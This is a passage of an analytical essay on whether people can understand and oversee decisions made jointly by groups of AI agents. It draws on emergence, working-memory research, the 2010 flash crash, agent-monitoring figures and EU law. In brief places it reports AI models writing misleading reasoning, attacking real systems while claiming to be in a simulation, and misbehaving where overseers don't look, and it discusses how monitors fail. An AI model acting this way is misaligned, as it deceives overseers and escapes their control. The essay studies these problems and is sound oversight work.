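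Humphreys also accepts that new mathematics could remove some of this opacity. In *The Philosophy of Simulation*, Frigg and Reiss doubt that simulations raise new philosophical problems. They imagine someone finding exact solutions to a model that scientists can now only simulate, and Humphreys agrees in his reply that the opacity would then disappear. So a process can look permanently opaque just because nobody has found the right description yet.

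### Outcomes that nobody can work out without running the system

Bedau (1997) makes a stronger argument in *Weak Emergence*. He calls a large-scale property of a system weakly emergent if it follows from the system's small-scale rules and external conditions, such as its starting state, but can be derived from them only by simulation, which means applying the rules step by step.

His main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It takes place on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive, and a live cell survives only if two or three were.

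Some patterns are easy to predict. In a row of three live cells, the two end cells each have one live neighbour and die, while the middle cell has two and survives. The cells directly above and below the middle cell have three and come alive. The row therefore becomes a column, and at the next step the column becomes a row again. Because the pattern is a row after every even number of steps, we can work out that it will be a row after a million steps without running the game.

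The R pentomino has only two more cells:

```
. X X
X X .
. X .
```

The R pentomino, a five-cell starting pattern in Conway's Game of Life, grows irregularly and throws off smaller patterns that travel across the grid. After 1,103 steps it settles into a stable state that fits in an area of 51 by 109 cells. When Bedau wrote, the only known way to find this out was to run the game. He adds that even a being with unlimited calculating speed would have to simulate it. If he is right, an AI system that explains the decisions of other AI systems would have to simulate those systems too.

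Bedau (2008), in *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?*, restates the idea in terms of explanation. He describes the explanation of a weakly emergent property as "incompressible" and compares it to the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's notion of a random sequence, which no description much shorter than the sequence can produce. Applied to the insurer, the argument would be that only the entire history of the run fully explains a refusal, and that this history is too long and tangled for anyone to grasp.

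A description of the rules of Life and the five starting cells fits on a postcard. It determines all 1,103 steps, but the work of getting from it to the outcome is long and can't be shortened. With language models, the description is long too, because it includes the billions of numbers in each network.

The argument is also much better at showing that people can't predict an outcome than that they can't explain it afterwards. Once someone has run a game of Life, they can explain many of its events briefly. For example, a block of cells may disappear because a glider, a small travelling pattern, crashed into it. The household is likewise asking about a run that has already happened, and the insurer can search the record for the events that mattered.

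Bedau says that a simulation can be too detailed for anyone to "survey", but that it can also hide simpler explanations at the large scale, so he leaves room for a short explanation even when the derivation is long. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, makes a simpler description part of the definition. On her account, a property that nobody can derive without simulation counts as weakly emergent only if the system's large-scale states can be compressed, meaning that they have a shorter description. Weak emergence in her sense therefore offers some help to someone looking for an explanation.

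### How many facts a person can consider together

Even a short explanation may be too much for a person if its parts depend on one another. In *How many variables can humans process?* (Halford, Baker and colleagues, 2005), psychologists tried to measure this limit. Each problem had a set of bar graphs and an unfinished description, which participants had to complete correctly. The participants were 30 academic staff and graduate students who were used to reading this kind of data.

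The graphs showed interactions between two to five variables, each with two values. For example, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference might be stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. A third variable could change the size of that difference, and so on. Each added variable doubles the number of bars, so the researchers compared one harder problem with two easier ones to keep the amount of reading similar.

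In a study by Halford and colleagues, participants' accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions among variables. On five-way interactions, they did no better than chance. Halford and colleagues conclude that a structure of four variables is at the limit of what people can process. *The Magical Mystery Four* gives a close figure of three to five meaningful items for the central memory store of young adults.

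The insurer's decision could easily depend on more than four interacting factors. Perhaps the nine-day delay counts only if the cause is unclear, the unclear cause counts only if the invoice has no date, the missing date counts only for claims above a certain amount, and the amount counts only for new customers. According to the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), Halford warned that overloaded workers may fall back on a simplified version of the task and make the wrong decision. A claims handler might similarly simplify the explanation and tell the household that the delay was to blame.

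But the researchers had to choose unfamiliar problems because people normally avoid the limit by grouping several facts into one. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005) gives the example of a baker who treats "cream butter, sugar and egg together" as a single step. People can also write things down and work through them slowly, which the experiment did not test. A handler with a pencil could follow the five conditions above one at a time.

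People can handle far more than five variables by grouping them. Suppose the insurer had ten agents instead of two and held a claim whenever an odd number of them raised a flag. If the flags were independent and equally likely to be up or down, knowing any nine of them would not help predict whether the claim was held. This is as strong an interaction as ten flags can have, and people couldn't read it off a set of 1,024 bars. But the rule is easy to understand because "an odd number of flags" is a single idea.

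Most possible rules have no such summary. Ten flags have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations, and a rule can hold or not hold the claim for each, so there are $2^{1{,}024}$ possible rules. There are fewer than $2^{1{,}000}$ descriptions shorter than 1,000 bits. Such descriptions can therefore cover at most

$$\frac{2^{1{,}000}}{2^{1{,}024}} = \frac{1}{2^{24}} \approx \frac{1}{17\text{ million}}$$

of the rules. For almost all the others, no explanation is much shorter than the full table. A person could look up any single claim in the table and see that the system held it, but could never find a general reason why.

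This proves that a joint decision could follow a rule that people can't understand in any useful sense, but not that real systems follow such rules. Engineers don't choose rules at random, and training tends to favour patterns that also work on new cases. Nobody has measured how often groups of language models use rules that can't be summarised.

### Concepts that people may not have

All of this assumes that people at least understand the individual facts. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) question that assumption in *Xeno-Interpretability*. They suggest that a language model may use "xeno-representations", distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. Their hypothetical example is a single feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a misleading cadence in a piece of music, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch that changes the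 result of a program. "An expectation that turns out wrong" roughly describes what these have in common, but the model might be grouping them by something more exact.

Researchers could still study such a feature by finding where it is in the network, recording what activates it, and changing it to see how the output changes. Pierucci and colleagues call this designation, and distinguish it from interpretation, which is saying what the feature represents. If the cover agent had such a feature, the insurer might be able to prove that it caused the finding but be unable to say what it represents in a letter to the household.

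In a group of agents, they argue, this creates "double opacity". People first have to work out how many messages combined to produce a decision. They then have to deal with agents whose internal states may have no human description. A message $s$ affects the action $a_B$ of the agent that receives it only through the internal state $\xi_B$ that it produces:

$$s \longrightarrow \xi_B \longrightarrow a_B.$$

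Two messages that look alike to a person might therefore produce different states, and two that look different might produce the same one.

The evidence for xeno-representations is thin. Pierucci and colleagues use a counting argument like the one about flags. A network with $N$ possible internal states allows $2^N$ ways to divide them into two groups, far more than anyone could describe briefly. But they accept that most of these divisions have no significance in the model, and that only experiments can show whether trained models use any that people have no name for. Researchers have mostly found familiar concepts inside models. Pierucci and colleagues reply that most methods start from human labels, so researchers find the concepts they were looking for. This criticism of the methods is fair, but it isn't evidence that models contain unfamiliar concepts.

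The two kinds of opacity also don't always compound each other. If the cover agent can pass on only one of three fixed findings, a nameless feature inside it makes it harder to explain why the agent reached its finding, but not how the group used that finding. Having both kinds of opacity is a bigger concern when agents exchange long, free-form messages.

### Simple rules at a coarser level

The most common objection to the strong claim is that a system can be too complicated to understand in detail and still follow simple rules at a larger scale. For example, nobody could list every driver's reasons for braking in a traffic jam. But jams form because cars are close together and drivers react late, so each driver brakes a little harder than the one in front. The slow patch then moves backwards along the road, whoever the drivers are.

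Bedau gives a similar example, the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregated neighbourhoods. The model includes almost nothing about the residents except that they know their neighbours' social class and prefer neighbours of their own class. These facts are enough to explain how segregation can arise. The best explanation of the July attack, a shared false belief about the scorer, was also of this kind.

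This is a strong reply, but someone has to find the coarse rule first, and a complete record of the details may not reveal it. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who pointed out that a computer could track every molecule in a glass of water and produce only a mountain of tape, with no sign of turbulence or temperature. People need concepts that aren't in the record to see those.

Finding the rule may also take many runs. In *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence*, Schmickl (2022) predicted the large-scale behaviour of the Game of Life with simple models of the whole grid, but only after fitting them to simulation data. A model that started from the rules for single cells failed. An insurer with ten thousand old claims could find its system's coarse rules by fitting a model to those claims. The July attack happened once, on a model that nobody outside OpenAI can run, so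 outsiders can't collect the repeated runs this method needs.

A coarse rule also works only while the details it omits don't change the decision. If the insurer's agents report in a different order and the same claims are still refused, the explanation can leave out the order. But if one phrase in the intake agent's summary can turn a payment into a refusal, the rule will be right about most claims but will wrongly predict payment when that phrase causes a refusal.

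### Looking only for what made the difference

Another objection is that the household asked only for the causes that made the difference between refusal and payment, not for the full history. Robertson and Wilson (2024), in *Levels of Explanation*, similarly note that a "why" question can have several correct answers, and that the context determines what is being asked. If a dated invoice would have led to payment, saying so is a useful answer even if nobody can follow the rest of the calculation.

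The R pentomino shows where this stops working. If someone removes any one of its five cells, the remaining four either die out or settle down within about ten steps. So every cell mattered to the 1,103 steps the full pattern takes to settle, and listing the cells that mattered just reproduces the starting pattern. The list doesn't explain why the number is 1,103 rather than 900.

A joint decision can be just as sensitive to small changes. Suppose the insurer makes fifty small changes to the household's letter, such as swapping two sentences or writing "pipe" instead of "pipework", and thirty of them turn the refusal into a payment. Each of those details affected the decision, but none is a reason to refuse a claim. The decision was therefore close to arbitrary. The household could easily understand that explanation, and it would give them good grounds for an appeal.

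The strong claim that the logic of a joint decision exceeds human comprehension is wrong for most questions about a single decision. A few changes usually affect the decision more than the rest, or so many affect it that people can understand the result as unstable. The claim is more plausible when it is about predicting what the system will do in every new case.

### What teams and instruments can understand

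Perhaps no single person needs to understand a joint decision. No physicist understands every part of a large particle detector, but the team as a whole can justify its results, because each part has someone who understands it.

Humphreys accepts the parallel but thinks that the opacity of simulations has a very different source. Someone has checked each piece of a divided scientific project, whereas nobody has checked most of the steps in a long computation, and adding people does little to change this. Bedau mentions the computer-generated proof of the four-colour theorem, the result that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. A person could work through that proof in principle but not in practice.

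Teams also need results that members can summarise for one another. As with the two flags, having an expert on each agent isn't enough, because someone still has to understand the combination. If the combination can't be summarised, that person faces the same problem as someone working alone.

Instruments help more, because a computer can test millions of changes to a claim and report the few that matter. The July investigators depended on AI analysts in this way, but those analysts too readily accepted what they read. People can trust an instrument they don't understand if they can check it against known answers, as they do with microscopes and thermometers. But there are hardly any known answers for checking explanations of what hundreds of agents did together.

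### Whether agents that talk are easier to understand

Some researchers in artificial life, the study of lifelike behaviour in artificial systems, think that groups of language models are unusually easy to understand (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026). Most models in the field are made of units simple enough to understand completely, like the cells in the Game of Life. A language model is far from simple, but people can question it, and it communicates with other agents in ordinary language. *Conversable Complexity* calls this property "interrogability".

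They list six sources of evidence about such agents. Four also apply to a single model: its behaviour, the effect of its inputs, the concepts in its internal states, and the circuits that process them. The other two, which matter especially for agents, are what the agent writes while reasoning or when asked to explain itself, and what it leaves in shared places, such as files, tool calls and notes. Because an agent's memory is often a text file, a researcher can edit a line of it, rerun the group and see what changes.

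Najarro and colleagues point to cases where such traces were enough to reconstruct what a group did. In one simulated society, researchers used the agents' recorded memories to follow how information spread and social ties grew. In another, called TerraLingua, an AI "anthropologist" reconstructed the society's history from its logs and the objects its agents made.

Before this paper, AI safety researchers had proposed dividing the work of one opaque model among several agents that handle small parts of a task and report to one another in plain language, hoping that people could then read the intermediate steps. The insurer's three agents at least leave behind "cause unclear" and "no date for the crack", whereas a single model that read the whole file might output only "refuse".

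Splitting the model also makes it necessary to explain how the findings combined. It helps only if the messages mean the same thing to the agents as they do to people, which is the main point in dispute.

There is good evidence that models' written reasoning can misstate what drove their answers, and in TriEx two models could use the same term for different things. Pierucci and colleagues describe a recent case at Anthropic in which Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, although it had reached the real internet. Making it clearer to the model that the internet was real didn't reliably stop its attacks. Anthropic then warned against inferring what the model "believed" from its chain of thought alone. An investigator who only asked the model why it had attacked might have accepted the simulation as the explanation.

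Messages can also become harder to read over time. Pierucci and colleagues cite work by Lee, Cho and Kiela in which agents began with human language and were then rewarded only for succeeding at a task. The agents' messages drifted away from ordinary language but remained useful to them. Kottur and colleagues found that agents could do a task almost perfectly using a code they had invented, though people could make little sense of the code. These were small experimental models, so they show what training can do rather than what today's systems do. But the July agents' abbreviated messages were also hard to read.

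Najarro and colleagues accept that what agents say can be deceptive or incomplete, and recommend checking it against other evidence. The two sides are therefore closer than they first appear. They disagree about how much of a joint decision remains unexplained after people have read all the messages, and neither side's general arguments can settle that.

One experiment could test whether the agents' messages carry more than people can see in them. Suppose the insurer reruns a refused claim 100 times and the system refuses it 90 times. Someone then rewrites every message between the agents in different words with the same meaning, and the insurer runs the claim another 100 times. If the system still refuses about 90 times, the agents were responding to what a person would read. If it refuses only 50 times, the original wording affected the decision in a way the reader missed. Repeating the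 test while the agents train together would show whether their language is drifting.

Another experiment would test what questioning adds. Researchers would ask each agent what would have changed its finding, make that change and rerun the system. They would do the same with a single model that handled the whole claim. If people predicted the group's new decisions better than the single model's, splitting the model would have made it easier to understand, as Najarro and colleagues expect. If the predictions failed even though every message was readable and the agents' answers sounded sensible, the result would favor Pierucci and colleagues' view. Researchers would still have to rule out the simpler explanation that people understood each message but couldn't keep track of how the messages combined.

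## Whether human oversight can keep pace, and what accountability can rest on

Even a joint decision that people could understand may take effect before anyone has understood it. Whether this happens depends on three lengths of time:

- The acting time, $T_a$, runs from the start of a decision until it takes effect.
- The stopping time, $T_s$, is how long a person needs to notice that something may be wrong and intervene.
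- The explaining time, $T_e$, is how long it takes someone to find out why the group is deciding as it is.

A person can stop a decision if $T_s < T_a$. If they must first understand the decision and find a bad reason behind it, they need $T_e + T_s < T_a$. Oversight that depends on understanding therefore fails whenever $T_e > T_a$, however quickly the person reacts.

Suppose the insurer's agents take 40 seconds to refuse the household's claim. A handler can put the claim on hold in 10 seconds, but she needs an afternoon to find out why the agents refused it. She can therefore hold every refusal or none, but she can't identify the ones with bad reasons in time to hold only those.

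The insurer can extend the acting time to most of a day, at almost no cost, by sending its refusals the next morning. It can also reverse a refusal a month later, so a late explanation is still useful. The problem is more serious when a decision does lasting harm within minutes, as has happened in financial markets.

### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered in about half an hour. Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traced the collapse to a mutual fund's automated order to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index. According to the blog post *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing*, the order was worth $4.1 billion, and the fund's program aimed to make up 9% of all trading.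 The program ignored price and sold more when other programs traded more, even if they were only trading with each other.

The other programs did trade more. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the regulators' account of a "hot potato" effect, in which high-frequency traders (firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second) mostly passed the same contracts back and forth. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 p.m., these firms traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

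At 2:45:28, about 13 minutes after the fund's program started, an automatic mechanism at the exchange halted trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Prices then steadied and began to recover, according to *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash* by SIFMA, a securities industry trade association. The mechanism stopped the fall without anyone having to understand what caused it.

The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the regulators' preliminary findings to May 18 and their final ones to September 30, 147 days after the crash. The explanation therefore took more than 15,000 times as long as the action.

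The same blog post criticised the final report for offering impressive graphs but few convincing answers, and Fortune (2016) notes that the exchange itself contested the SEC's account. In *The Flash Crash* (2011), the economists Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues used detailed trading records to conclude that high-frequency traders didn't trigger the crash but made it worse by how they responded to the selling. By May 2014, Kirilenko and colleagues described the traders' contribution as demanding to trade immediately, ahead of everyone else. The version of the paper in Cambridge's repository emphasises that the traders' trading pattern did not change when prices fell.

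These findings are compatible because the harm came from how high-frequency programs interacted with the fund's selling and with one another. Each program might have behaved as it did on any other day, so even a complete account of each one could contain nothing unusual.

Another possible cause became public almost five years after the crash, when police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London. The CFTC's *Release Number 7156-15* alleged that for over two hours before the fall, his algorithm had put close to $200 million of downward pressure on the E-mini's price. In 2016, Sarao admitted manipulating the market on at least 12 days, including the day of the crash, according to the CFTC's *Release Number 7486-16*. But the CFTC claimed only that he contributed to conditions that led to the crash, and the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing*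 (2020) still said that his trades "may have contributed". Nobody has established how much else would have had to change for his orders to be decisive, so nobody can assign him a degree of responsibility in Chockler and Halpern's sense.

Some of the 147 days presumably went into collecting records and agreeing on a text, so the figure doesn't measure how hard the crash was to understand. On the other hand, the causes were still in dispute years later, even though the trading programs of 2010 were far simpler than language models and their owners could read the code.

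### Price movements faster than a person can react

The flash crash lasted long enough for people to watch it, but some price swings are too fast for that. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues searched US share prices from January 2006 to February 2011 for crashes and spikes that took less than 1.5 seconds. A crash counted if the price ticked down at least ten times without ticking up and fell by more than 0.8%. A spike was the same in the other direction. They found 18,520 of these events, or about 14 per trading day.

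For comparison, they note that a chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds to realise she is in trouble. They found many more events at durations around and below that, and the sizes of these events followed a different statistical pattern. They interpret this as a shift from a market of people and machines to one of machines alone, in which crowds of competing algorithms produce the crashes.

The evidence that the events were fast is much better than the evidence that crowds caused them, because price data don't show who traded. In *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) studied the four most volatile months of the same period and blamed the market's rules, especially those for intermarket sweep orders, which let a trader take the offers on one exchange without that exchange checking for better prices elsewhere. If they are right, one large order could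 cause a crash in a fraction of a second, and there would be no joint decision to explain. Johnson and colleagues also link the events to the 2008 financial crisis, but a fixed threshold of 0.8% will catch more events when prices in general are swinging widely.

Whichever explanation is right, stopping the agents took longer than they took to act, so no person could have intervened in one of these events while it was happening.

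### How many agents are now at work

Agents built on language models act more slowly than trading programs, but companies run many of them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes figures on how the company oversees its own agents. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Over the month, an automated monitor analysed more than a billion of their decisions, or about 370 per second.

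Spending ten seconds on each decision would take people about 2.8 million hours. That is a month's full-time work for roughly 17,000 people, or more than one person for every two agents.

Anthropic doesn't have people review every action. A monitor screens each one before it runs, usually within seconds, and in August it blocked about 21,000 decisions, or one in 47,000. A separate system reviews the agents' activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 cases a week reach a person.

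These are the company's own figures, and they need careful interpretation. Thirty thousand agents running at once are not making a single joint decision, and many of the billion decisions may be as minor as opening a file. The low rate of blocking could mean that the agents rarely do anything wrong or that the monitor misses most of what they do wrong.

### What overseeing agents does to people

People may be poor overseers even when they have enough time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that today's agents are badly designed for oversight and that using them erodes the abilities oversight requires.

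Mitchell and colleagues criticize the design for giving one person too much to do. Someone who gives an agent a task also has to approve its steps, judge whether they are safe, check its facts and foresee side effects. The material they have to review is long, dense and scattered across components. The agent also requests permission so often that people stop reading what they approve, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". They cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

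The argument about lost skills goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge, who described the "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a machine can do, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared she is for the rare case the machine can't handle. Suppose the insurer's handler spends two years reading summaries from agents that are nearly always right. If all the agents then misjudge an unusual pipe, she may no longer know enough about pipes to notice.

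Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop, though they have not measured it. Developers often train and evaluate agents on signs of user approval, so if tired overseers approve whatever sounds fluent and confident, training could reward agents for producing reports that are easy to approve.

Mitchell and colleagues' position paper draws on other people's studies, and the evidence is uneven. Decades of research document automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. The evidence that overseeing agents causes lasting loss of skill is thinner. It consists partly of programmers' self-reports and partly of a study in which people who used a language model to write essays showed reduced brain connectivity, but writing an essay is a different task from supervising agents. Mitchell and colleagues call for more research in real workplaces.

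They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents' abilities are growing faster than people can adjust. This is a good reason to expect oversight to remain difficult, but it doesn't show that the lost skills can't be recovered.

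An insurer could test the claim on its own staff by planting known errors among the real cases, such as one wrongful refusal a week, and recording how often handlers catch them. This is one of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues recommend. If the catch rate falls over a year while the errors stay equally hard to spot, the handlers are getting worse at oversight. However, the test is a form of workplace surveillance, and managers might use the results to rate handlers rather than to give them a rest.

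### Keeping control without understanding every decision

Few people propose that a person should understand every decision in advance. The practical proposals are ways to keep some control when that is impossible, and each has a drawback.

The insurer could reserve its handlers' attention for actions that nobody can undo, such as paying money to a stranger. But it is difficult to decide in advance which actions those are when several agents decide together. The messages "cause unclear" and "the invoice gives no date" are each harmless, but together they may produce a refusal. Even a refusal can't be reversed in practice if the household has thrown out the carpets that an assessor would need to see. This approach also helps least with decisions that are both important and too complicated to follow in time. *AI Agents Shouldn’t Go Where Humans Cannot See*, an opinion piece on Mondaq, argues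 that having a human in the loop is now impossible in exactly those cases.

A cheaper method is to check a random sample, which Mondaq's *Governing AI That Acts, Part 2* recommends along with audits and fixed rules for when to stop. If a share $p$ of decisions is wrong and a handler checks $n$ of them perfectly, the chance that she finds at least one error is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If 5% of decisions are wrong, a sample of 100 will almost certainly contain an error. If one in a thousand is wrong, the chance is only about 10%, and a reviewer would need to check about 3,000 decisions to raise it to 95%. Sampling therefore finds common faults with few checks but needs many to find rare ones, and it does nothing for a household whose claim wasn't in the sample. It can also find an error too late to prevent harm. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer based on fieldwork in a computational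 biology laboratory, warns that agents move fast and act across many systems, so a small mistake can cascade.

Automatic halts are fast enough, as the halt in E-mini trading showed, because they respond to a threshold and need no explanation. But they can move the trouble elsewhere. When trading in the E-mini stopped, disruption spread to individual shares, where the systems of firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had also paused. Thresholds can produce false alarms too. If the insurer's system stopped whenever refusals doubled within an hour, it would catch some malfunctions, but it might also stop the morning after a flood in an area where few contracts cover flooding.

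Other AI systems can watch the agents at full speed, as Anthropic's monitor does. The insurer then has to know how well the monitor works, which is a smaller version of the original problem. Planted errors help here too, because they show how many faults the monitor misses. But the analysts in the July 2026 investigation were also AI agents, and they were too quick to believe what they read. Mitchell and colleagues add that an agent able to predict what its overseer won't inspect could limit its misbehaviour to those areas. A monitor that screens one action at a time would also let through every step of the household's refusal. Anthropic says its monitoring is also meant to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents, but the published figures don't show how well it does this.

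The last option is to deliberately slow the system down. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people record their own view before they see the agent's, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind. They acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance. A day's delay does the insurer little harm, but a day isn't enough to understand a refusal that takes weeks to explain. A one-second delay could ruin a trading firm unless its rivals had to wait too, so slowing down often requires a rule that binds everyone.

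### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's outputs, and intervene or override them. Article 14 also calls for a stop button or a similar way to bring the system to a safe halt. It doesn't require a person to understand each decision before it takes effect, so a system with a long explaining time could still comply. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether people can realistically do these things at each decision.

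Under Article 86, a person can demand an explanation when a company bases a decision on certain high-risk AI systems and the decision seriously affects them. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and it must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

Most of this isn't in force yet. An amending law known as the Omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, it moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and the later one to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 14 follows these dates. Whether Article 86 does is less clear, because it is in a different chapter of the Act but covers only high-risk systems.

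Neither article would help this household, even if it lived in the EU. The Act's list covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, not claims for water damage in a garage. If the same three agents set the price of someone's health insurance, both articles would normally apply.

The household has a better chance under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. It gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a significant, purely automated decision about them. The EU Court of Justice explained what this means in case C-203/22, decided on February 27, 2025. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check had rated her finances as too weak.

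The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The company might tell her how much different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claimed that the information was a trade secret, it would have to give the information to the authority or court, which would weigh her rights against the company's.

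The hypothetical insurer has dropped human review, so its refusal is probably an automated decision of this kind. Sending the household all the agents' messages would not satisfy the court. A true statement such as "if you had reported the damage within two days, the system would have paid" might satisfy it, and the insurer can check whether that statement is true by rerunning the claim with only the reporting time changed.

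Neither this judgment nor the text of the AI Act settles what to do when several agents decide, and at least four points remain open:

- The insurer may have no written principle for combining its agents' findings. It is unclear whether it could meet the court's standard by describing what the system usually does.
- One changed fact may mislead, since the delay may have mattered only because the cause was unclear.
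- The cover agent might belong to another company. In an earlier case, C-634/21, the court held that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, "cause unclear" might count as a decision, and the household might have to ask two companies for explanations.
- A safe halt is harder to define for a group. If the insurer stops only the documents agent, the others may treat its silence as a finding that nothing is wrong.

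### Whether accountability needs an explanation at all

Some people think this effort is misplaced. In Mint's *Don't ask AI to explain itself*, a partner at the law firm Trilegal calls it a "reductionist fallacy" to insist on explaining what a group of agents does. He argues that nobody can explain a network of agents by questioning one of them, just as nobody can understand a beehive from the flight of one bee. He would set rules the system must never break, monitor whether it keeps them, and let people intervene when it doesn't. If an agent hedges a currency, for example, its operator would need to know whether it stayed within its risk limits, but not why it chose that hedge.

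He is right about the single bee, but biologists do explain what hives do by studying how bees signal to one another, so his comparison only counts against explaining a group through one member. His proposal is more convincing than his argument for it, because a program can check fixed rules as fast as agents act, and the rules can cover the group as well as its members. For example, the insurer could block any refusal unless a majority of its agents had found the same condition unmet. This rule would have blocked the three agents' refusal of a claim for which both conditions had majority support.

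Testing outcomes has a different limit. Even if experts agree with 98% of the system's refusals, the household doesn't know whether its claim is in the other 2%. A Royal Society briefing that Brookings summarises lists several purposes that explanations should serve. Outcome tests can serve some of these, such as building confidence that a system works and protecting against bias, but they help less with giving people some agency in decisions that affect them.

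Repair, appeal and blame all depend on knowing causes, as those who want explanations say, but to different degrees. Engineers can sometimes make a system safer without knowing what caused a failure. In June 2010, more than three months before the final report on the flash crash, the SEC approved automatic pauses in trading for individual shares. A pause limits the damage from a fall whatever started it, but preventing another fall would have required knowing what started the flash crash.

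*Arguing with AI* (Diakopoulos, 2026) describes an idealised appeals process in which the affected person learns of the decision, may ask for an explanation, considers whether to object, and presents an argument. The system may then defend its decision with reasons, and someone rules on the dispute. In principle, the household could win without knowing what caused the refusal, by proving that the storm cracked the pipe and that the contract covers storms. The explanation matters earlier, when they are deciding whether to gather a dated invoice or weather records.

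Someone can be blamed for misconduct without anyone knowing how much harm it caused. Sarao was liable for placing orders that he meant to cancel, and the authorities could establish this largely from records of the orders. They didn't have to settle how much he had contributed to the crash, but someone seeking compensation for losses in the crash would have to prove that contribution.

Records of who did what are therefore a reasonable middle course. In *Transparency in Agentic AI*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) propose a standard "Minimal Explanation Packet" for each outcome. It would contain a summary of the agents' plan, the inputs and outputs of their tools, digital fingerprints that reveal whether anyone has altered the evidence, and information on policies and fairness. They haven't tested the packet in a working system or with users.

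In TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, an executive at a network company objects that a log of an agent's actions reveals almost nothing about why it took them. That is true of logs that people only store, but a record is much more useful if someone can run the decision again from it. For that, the insurer has to keep each agent's full input, its instructions, the exact version of its model and the order of the messages. This takes storage and means keeping the household's personal data for longer, and the rerun may be impossible if a supplier withdraws the model.

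With such a record, the insurer could tell the household what each agent found, how the findings led to the refusal, and which changes would have led to payment. A court could check all of this months later, even though the agents decided in 40 seconds. The record wouldn't show why the cover agent's network produced "cause unclear" when given that summary. To support that output, the insurer could offer only evidence from other claims that the agent is usually right about pipes like this one.
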